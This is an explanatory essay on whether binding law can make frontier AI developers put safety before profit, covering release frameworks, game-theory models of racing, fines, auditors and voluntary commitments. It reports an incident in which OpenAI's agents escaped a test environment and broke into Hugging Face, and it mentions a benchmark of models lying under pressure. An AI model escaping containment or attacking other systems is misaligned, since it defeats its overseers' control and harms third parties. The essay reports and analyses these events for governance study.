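# Whether policy alone can make AI companies put safety before profit

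## Why safety and profit can conflict at an AI company

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies also decide when a model is safe enough to release. Waiting costs them money, while much of the harm from a bad release could fall on other people. Governments have begun to regulate these decisions, but it is unclear whether public policy can change them by itself, or only when combined with pressure from whistleblowers, journalists, campaigners and customers, and a company structure that supports safety.

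Public policy here means binding action by the state: laws, regulators' decisions, court rulings and government orders. A company's promise to a government does not count, because no law obliges the company to keep it. "Policy alone" means binding state action that changes what a company does without help from other pressures. A law may need campaigners to get it through a legislature and, once it is in force, an employee to tell the regulator that the company is breaking it.

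### How a company decides to release a model

A release decision is a company's choice of whether, when and with what safeguards to make a model available to the public or its own staff. Staff use matters because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) accordingly sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

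Many developers tie the decision to a safety framework, their own document listing dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards each one triggers. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to require parts of it by law.

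OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI set two capability thresholds in each area. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new way for such harm to happen. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

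1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for deeper work, such as expert attempts at misuse.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the ways harm could come about, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
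4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board can reverse it.

The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can decide without it, and can accept whatever risk remains. The board is a stronger check, at least formally. OpenAI (2025) stated that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quoted the testimony and noted that little else is public about when and why the committee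 intervened.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to competition. It must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

GPT-6 Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability and slowed its development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra crossed the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI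 judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the rollout began within days.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level, and it expected to update the framework before any model got there. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not done so and was improvising the safeguards for Astra. OpenAI was therefore writing the safety standard for a product it was waiting to release.

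### What delay costs, and who bears the harm

The Astra case shows roughly how much computing power and time safety measures can take. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which samples everything the model produces, adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs. Chips used for monitoring are unavailable for training the next model or serving customers. The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

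A model on hold also earns nothing, and customers who want its abilities can buy from a rival. Safety measures can still make a model less useful to customers after release. OpenAI warned Astra's users that safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer networks. Researchers can also leave for a company where their work ships sooner, though it is hard to say how many would do so over a safety delay.

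Investors' money gives an AI company more to lose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, against $141 billion raised from investors. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI, and that it will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares lower.

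The company bears all of these costs, but much of the possible harm would fall on people outside the transaction. Economists call such harm an externality, and the company does not count it because others bear it. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) describe how companies race to market when breakthroughs bring large rewards and there is no liability for harm. They do so because they gain the advantage of being first and do not bear the full loss if the product proves dangerous.

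Some invented numbers make the mechanism plain. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The delay is worth $5 billion to society as a whole. If the company would have to pay only $50 billion of the damage, because courts would not award more or because it could not pay more, the delay is worth $0.5 billion to the company. Its executives can believe every word of the safety team's report and still lose money by waiting. (Formal models of competition add what rivals do in the meantime.)

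Anthropic's prospectus is a real example of the same split. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a prospectus is meant to tell investors what they could lose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

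### When safety pays

Safety and profit do not always conflict. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts or code wants the agent to follow instructions, and a developer that cannot offer this loses the sale. For this reason, Bryan and Teodoridis expect ordinary competition, such as competition to write better code, to produce some control over AI even when companies are not thinking about safety. Scandals also cost money. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the ways a misbehaving agent could hurt investors: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. He adds that safety is central to Anthropic's brand.

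This argument is sound for failures that customers notice, but weaker for rare disasters that hit third parties and for models that no customer is using yet. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack. It was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped, and its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had better protection on the products it sold, roughly as one would expect from the commercial incentive, although one incident cannot establish a pattern.

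### The pressures on a release decision

Besides customers and rivals, nine kinds of pressure can bear on the choice.

- Voluntary commitments are public promises that no law obliges a company to keep, so their force depends on what it costs the company to break them.
- Transparency laws make a company publish its safety plans or report incidents, without setting the safety level itself.
- Independent audits are checks of a company's safety claims by a body it does not control; a recent step in this direction is OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four outside groups began work inside the company in November 2026.
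- Government orders tell a particular company to do something or stop doing it.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and it turns part of the externality back into a cost for the company.
- Whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to an authority, an outside body or the public.
- The press finds and spreads information that can move customers, investors and legislators.
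- Advocacy groups campaign for laws and watch whether companies and officials keep to them.
- Company structure, including the powers of the board and the duties of directors, affects whose interests executives have to consider.

Transparency laws, government orders and liability are public policy. An audit is policy if a law requires it, but a voluntary commitment if the company invites the auditors in. Company structure can also be partly policy and partly voluntary. For example, OpenAI made some of its present safety arrangements as concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

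### Three positions

Supporters of binding rules argue that if a company does not pay for the harm it causes, being careful means giving up money, and rivals who refuse to do so will gain. A rule for everyone removes that disadvantage. Anthropic's reported position that slowing down makes sense only across the industry fits this argument, as does the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival does. On this view, binding rules are necessary, and they could be sufficient with a capable regulator and large enough penalties. Other industries have rules of this kind, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, borrows from them. It says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but does not specify that the state should impose the requirement.

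Others accept the need for rules but doubt that rules enforce themselves. A regulator can act only on what it knows, and the company knows far more. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned no sooner. The public knows from the board committee chair's testimony in a lawsuit that the committee delayed two models. Safety staff are another source of information, but management can dismiss them. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

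The case against early rules is that regulators can foresee little. Bryan and Teodoridis note that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, ran to over 100 pages but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". They also cite nuclear power, where by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for proven reactor designs. The industry settled on light water reactors, which even then did not look like the most promising type for safety or efficiency. Early limits on AI could similarly block the research that would make it controllable. They prefer to hold developers liable after harm occurs, and would restrict them in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.

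Bryan and Teodoridis's position leaves more room for the state than "self-regulation" suggests, since liability is public policy too. When they wrote in September 2024, AI agents breaking into other companies' systems was a forecast. Since the summer of 2026 it has been a specific and foreseeable harm, so some rules that might have failed their test then would now pass it. Governments still face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed.

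### What would show that a pressure worked

Companies rarely announce that they changed a release because somebody forced them to, but three kinds of evidence can help show it. The simplest is timing, since the decision should change after the pressure begins, preferably soon after. Internal documents and sworn testimony are better because they can show what executives were worried about before they had a public explanation. Kolter's testimony is good evidence that a board committee delayed models, but weak evidence of why, since he gave no reasons that are public.

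Comparing a company with others that were not under the same pressure can help show whether the pressure caused a change. If the others made the same change at the same time, something else probably caused it.

OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August 2026, when its own framework called for caution, the Hugging Face break-in was in the news, and the company was subject to new law. All three gave it reason to slow down, so the timing alone doesn't show which one led to the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet Californian and European requirements, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Breaking that commitment exposes it to penalties in California. A frontier developer under the same laws, with an equally capable model and no break-in, would make a useful comparison, but there are few such companies and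 they watch each other closely.

Sometimes we can instead compare changes within one company. OpenAI's framework for regulators applies mostly to models it has released externally. But OpenAI also paused training runs well before any release, citing the break-in, so the incident explains that part of the slowdown better than the statute does. How long a change lasts also matters. The training pause lasted two weeks, while OpenAI made the monitoring, which adds 20% overhead, a standing requirement for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

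## What economic models say about competition, fines and safety

A company that holds back an AI model loses little if its rivals also wait, but if they release theirs, it loses customers and the public faces much the same danger anyway. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models leave out most of what happens inside a real company, but they help show how large a penalty has to be and how a badly placed rule can fail.

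### A two-company example

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model. Each can either take care, by finishing its safety tests and fixing the problems it finds, or cut corners and release early. Each company's earnings, in invented units, depend on both companies' choices, and the possible payoffs are the same for both.

| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 10 | 4 |
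| Company cuts corners | 14 | 6 |

If a company's rival takes care over safety, the company earns 14 by cutting corners, because it wins customers while the rival is still testing, and 10 by taking care too. If the rival cuts corners, the company earns 6 by doing the same and 4 by taking care. The company therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both companies cut corners and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both took care.

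If a regulator fines companies that cut corners, each company will weigh what it gains by doing so against the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Cutting corners brings in an extra 4 against a careful rival and an extra 2 against a careless one. Once the expected penalty exceeds 4, care is therefore each company's best choice whatever the other does.

When the expected penalty is between 2 and 4, one company obeys the rule and the other breaks it. At a penalty of 3, for example, a company facing a careful rival earns more by cutting corners (11 against 10), while a company facing a careless rival earns more by taking care (4 against 3). The company that obeys the rule therefore earns 4, and the one that breaks it earns 11.

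If the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 40, twice what two careful companies earn together. If employees' tips or news stories raise the chance of detection to four in ten, a fine just above 10 is enough. Customers can also reduce the fine needed. If a company expects to lose 3 in sales by cutting corners, the expected fine has to make up only the remaining 1. This arithmetic doesn't rule out policy working alone, but the fine has to be much larger without other pressures.

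The example assumes that two careless companies earn less than two careful ones, but not every model does. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game in which each company earns 1.0 per round if both play safe and 2.0 if both play unsafe. The downside of unsafe play comes only later, through risk that builds up over the race. Companies that focus mainly on the next few rounds would have little reason to welcome a safety rule that binds them both.

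### What real fines amount to

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is about $109 million a day, or $75,000 a minute. New York's new law allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which equals about 13 minutes of revenue. The European Union can fine a company this size up to 3% of its yearly turnover, which at the third-quarter rate would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

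A company pays these fines only if a regulator catches it. At a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty is $100,000 in New York and $120 million in Europe. Suppose, as before, that a month's delay costs a company $1 billion. To deter a violation, a regulator that catches one in ten would need a fine of more than $10 billion, a quarter of OpenAI's revenue. The European maximum would be enough only if the chance of detection were above five in six.

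Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how a fine would affect OpenAI, because the company spends far more than it earns. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion in the same quarter. A $1.2 billion fine would have added about 11% to that loss, and investors would have had to cover the increase.

The calculation leaves out several things that make breaking a rule more expensive. A regulator may be able to fine a company for each further violation, so how a law counts violations can matter more than the maximum fine for each one. A court may order a company to withdraw a model or change how it operates, and losing its best product for a month could cost the company more than the fine. Business customers may also leave a supplier that has broken a safety law. However, companies can contest a fine for years. The 13-minute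 figure is therefore a good reason to doubt that the size of a $1 million fine deters anyone, but it doesn't reliably estimate everything a company risks by breaking the law.

### What makes companies willing to take care

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies in this position would cooperate. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They wrote that in most industries, customers, liability and regulation give companies a profit motive for safety. They expected each to be weaker in AI, partly because of externalities. Customers also cannot judge the safety of a complex system, and developers may overestimate it themselves. Regulators lack technical knowledge, and companies can move to another country.

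Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made safety failures expensive for them. They give a similar account of nuclear power, where an industry body inspects plants and shares good practice. That body's success may depend on its agreement with the government regulator, which can impose real sanctions. Both examples support using a combination of pressures rather than policy alone, but neither shows how much each pressure contributes.

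They also put the two-company problem in general form. Let *p* be the chance, in a company's own estimate, that its rival will take care. Taking care is the better bet if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is the company's payoff if both take care, *b* if it alone takes care, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. Five changes therefore help. Companies can trust each other more, gain more from shared care, lose less when a rival fails to return it, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or suffer more when everyone is careless.

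Trust does not always help. With the numbers in the table, the left side is 4 + 6*p* and the right side is 6 + 8*p*, which is always larger, so even a company that fully trusts its rival cuts corners. But if customers' reactions lower the reward for cutting corners alone from 14 to 9, the right side becomes 6 + 3*p*, and taking care is the better choice whenever *p* is above two-thirds. An independent audit could then change a company's decision by showing that its rival is being careful. A law that binds both companies could do the same, provided each believes the regulator will enforce it against the other.

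### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

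Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is high, a team gains little advantage by skimping on safety.

Risk falls when enmity is lower and when skill matters more, and it usually rises with the number of teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed.

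The result on information is more surprising. Take two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the formulas give no risk of disaster at all. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind lowers its safety until the rival no longer gains by cutting further. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for close races and easy ones alike, and the extra chance of winning is not worth the added danger. (There is an exception. When skill matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than private information.)

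This is a weak argument against transparency laws. In the model, the teams learn about each other's capabilities, while transparency laws mainly cover safety plans and incidents. The teams also race only once, so they can't respond later to what a rival does.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and continually adjust how fast they advance, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading model is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing at full speed no longer makes sense for either, and they can hold back without government intervention. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

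Both companies may gain from restraint only when the risk of disaster is high. Suppose their profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Slowing to that pace would cut their profit growth by about five percentage points, so restraint benefits both only if the risk of disaster is above roughly 5% a year. This threshold counts only the companies' own losses, not harm to anyone else.

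Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its internal models until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their assumptions fit the present industry better than those of a single-race model, since frontier developers release models repeatedly and follow each other's progress. Neither economic model includes a regulator, but the finding on secrecy is a reason to require companies to disclose what they have built before they release it.

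### How a weak rule can lower safety

Rules can also fail because they apply to the wrong company. A frontier developer often sells access to a general model, which a specialist firm then adapts for customers such as hospitals or law offices. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a government sets a minimum safety level for such a product. In the paper's basic example, the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally. A safer product earns more, but each additional improvement in safety costs more than the last.

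1. Without regulation, the developer puts in 0.25 units of safety and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50.
2. The government then requires the finished product to reach 0.45 and makes the specialist alone responsible. The product already passes, so the rule looks harmless.
3. The developer realises that the specialist now has to reach 0.45 whatever happens, and cuts its own contribution to zero. It earns 0.225 from safety this way, compared with 0.1875 before, because it still gets half the revenue and no longer pays for any of the work.
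4. The specialist does all the work itself and stops at 0.45, since going further would cost it more than it would earn.

The rule lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.45. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 also lowers safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a somewhat higher one raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games with the same kind of costs, some weak rule will lower safety, provided both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation.

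Suppose the government instead regulates both firms, requiring a safety level of 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the finished product. Safety doubles, and each firm's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rule, each firm would have left part of the work to the other. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation that also binds it.

The backfiring result depends on how one models the market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, added several competing specialists who bargain with the developer over fees, and found no backfiring. In his model, minimum standards raise safety investment whether they apply to the developer or the specialists, although strict ones reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Without regulation, the developer may still invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit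 of its safety work. Tsoy considers errors such as toxic output and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Neither paper shows how often real rules backfire, but both give reasons to regulate the developer directly, and the developer also makes the release decision.

### Paying auditors to look

Somebody still has to check that the developer follows any rule placed on it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. These regulators would compete for clients and could impose requirements or collect fines. The government would supervise them. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explains that the government would also set the outcomes the regulators have to achieve. The danger is that companies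 will choose the most lenient regulator.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) modelled how a government should pay such auditors when it cannot tell good ones from bad. In the main example, good auditing costs 1 unit more than bad auditing and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while bad auditing catches none. Companies that are caught can then work only half as fast as careful ones. The penalty is lost time, which may matter more than money to a company in a race.

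In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep companies safe. Companies can see how good their auditor is, and they behave safely when the auditor is good. A good auditor therefore finds nothing, earns no bounty and ends up 1 unit worse off than a bad one. Auditors then stop investing in better methods, and companies go back to cutting corners on safety.

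Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from those who miss unsafe conduct. In their model, a good auditor who is paid 1.2 and whose clients behave well ends up with 0.2. A bad auditor's clients cut corners, so it must return the payment and ends up with nothing. Many auditors then choose to be good where it matters, though some still become complacent.

A government regulator with the same 60% detection rate prevented more unsafe conduct. It also slowed companies down when the risks were low, so Bova et al. prefer private auditors under government supervision. But they find that overregulation is no longer a major concern once the harm to outsiders is large, for example a fifth of the benefit of having the technology sooner. Someone who expects harm on that scale from frontier models has less reason to prefer private auditors.

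Two features of the model make its results optimistic for this industry. It has 50 AI companies, and paying auditors helps less when there are only 10, which is still more than the handful at the frontier. The government also has to discover what an auditor missed before it can take back the payment. Without its own inspectors, it would depend on whistleblowers, journalists or accident victims.

### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

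Some advocates of binding rules argue that competition prevents any company that puts safety before profit from staying at the frontier. Training a frontier model takes so much money that only large technology companies and big investors can provide it. These funders expect a return, and they would back a rival if a developer seemed likely to shelve an expensive model for reasons beyond its legal risk. Researchers would then move to the rival because it had more computing power. Developers that gave up profit would fall behind, leaving only profit-maximisers at the frontier, whatever their founders intended. On this view, safety frameworks and unusual company structures survive only while they cost little, and anyone who wants safer AI should concentrate on the law.

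The argument doesn't depend on anyone being greedy, only on developers needing outside money, and there is good evidence that they do. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue last quarter, and The Straits Times reported that it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A developer owned by a profitable company, such as Google DeepMind, depends less on new investors, although its parent company still has shareholders.

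The assumption that funders can easily switch is weaker. An investor with billions in one developer would damage its own stake by withdrawing. The argument also depends on falling behind being hard to reverse, and the evidence for that is mixed. Askell and colleagues point to research suggesting that late entrants to a market often do better than the first. In 2026 OpenAI recovered from a period of slower growth. If a company can lose ground for a few months and regain it, it can take some precautions that no law requires.

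The clearest evidence against the claim would be a developer that gave up a large sum for safety without pressure from the law, a scandal or customers, and was still at the frontier with its funding intact two years later. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 falls well short of this. Investors evidently did not abandon the company, but a profit-maximiser might also have paused that briefly after an embarrassing break-in. If every act of restraint counts as long-term profit-seeking, though, no evidence could refute the claim. A fairer test is whether companies drop their safeguards as the cost of keeping them rises.

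Askell and colleagues consider a worst case in which companies seek only profit. They do not find it plausible, and they warn that treating companies as if it were true can be self-fulfilling. Even then, large enough expected penalties would change what companies do. But these companies would also have a strong incentive to lobby against such penalties, so someone else would have to get them into law.

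## Promises to governments, from 2023 to 2026

The US government first tried to influence how frontier developers test and release their models by asking for promises, with no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

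1. test their models by having people inside and outside the company attack them (red-teaming), looking for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking
2. share information about dangers, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies and governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
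5. help people recognise AI-made audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
7. research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

None of the eight commitments set a level of danger at which a company had to hold a model back. The July version covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only future models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

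### Did the companies keep the 2023 commitments?

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this from public documents. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

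The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) This commitment matters for safety because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Some of the 11 had little to protect, since they largely do not develop models themselves.

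These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. A company that scored zero for protecting weights may have protected them but kept its defences secret to avoid helping thieves. But Wang and colleagues point out that every indicator on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much risk. Scores can also overstate how well a company did. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Similarly, OpenAI's 83% doesn't show that its tests were good.

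Even perfect conduct would not show that the promises caused it. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The study does not compare the companies with their own earlier practice or with companies that never signed, so it cannot separate the effect of the promise from that of being a large developer with a safety team.

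On the individual indicators, companies disclosed most where disclosure was good for business, and least where it would have shown that someone else had a say in a release. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection published evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, partly by making those teams' assessments a step before launch. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, published no such evidence. Security concerns could explain some of the secrecy, but hardly why a company would not describe its safety team's authority.

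Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 investigation in which MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on information sharing and public reporting. Its results largely agree with the scores, although both depend on what the companies chose to reveal.

### The Seoul commitments

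At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained a promise that dealt more directly with whether to release a model. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, in which each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

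The first part of the promise probably changed what some companies did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, and that timing is hard to explain otherwise. Not every signatory complied. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, found that Z.ai still had no published framework and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Both were by then more than a year late, and neither had faced a penalty.

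A company needs little more than staff time to publish a framework. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. This suggests that the Seoul promise led several companies to write a first version and that the prospect of binding law led them to add detail, though the only evidence is again the timing.

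The second part of the promise could require a company to give up a product. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft framework ready by the Paris deadline. It said it would finish the document within three months, missed that date too, and published the final version in August 2025. In it, xAI said it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it otherwise gives.

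That same month xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, although it had exceeded the limit in the company's own tests. xAI said it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. This may be a fair judgement of the danger of one coding model, but xAI made it when the product was ready to sell, and nobody outside the company had to accept it. Keeping to the limit would have delayed a product in a crowded market, while exceeding it brought only some criticism. The Future of Life Institute later concluded that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

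In early 2026, critics questioned whether Google had done the safety testing called for by its update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends more time on hard problems. Developers now improve their models in small, frequent steps, and a company can treat each step as a new model that needs its own tests or as an extension of a model it has already assessed. The 2023 commitments leave this decision to the company, since they cover only models that are "overall more powerful" than its current best. Testing every update would slow releases, so developers have a financial reason to treat updates as extensions.

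### How outside groups grade the companies

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in 2025. Its 65 criteria, drawn from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power handle danger, covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored only 52%, so SaferAI was asking for some things that no company did. Most companies did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate. The scores may not reflect how careful a company is in practice, because SaferAI graded documents.

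The Future of Life Institute looks at more than documents. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, whistleblower protection and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

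| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F |

The grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. No company scored above D+ in that category. The institute stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

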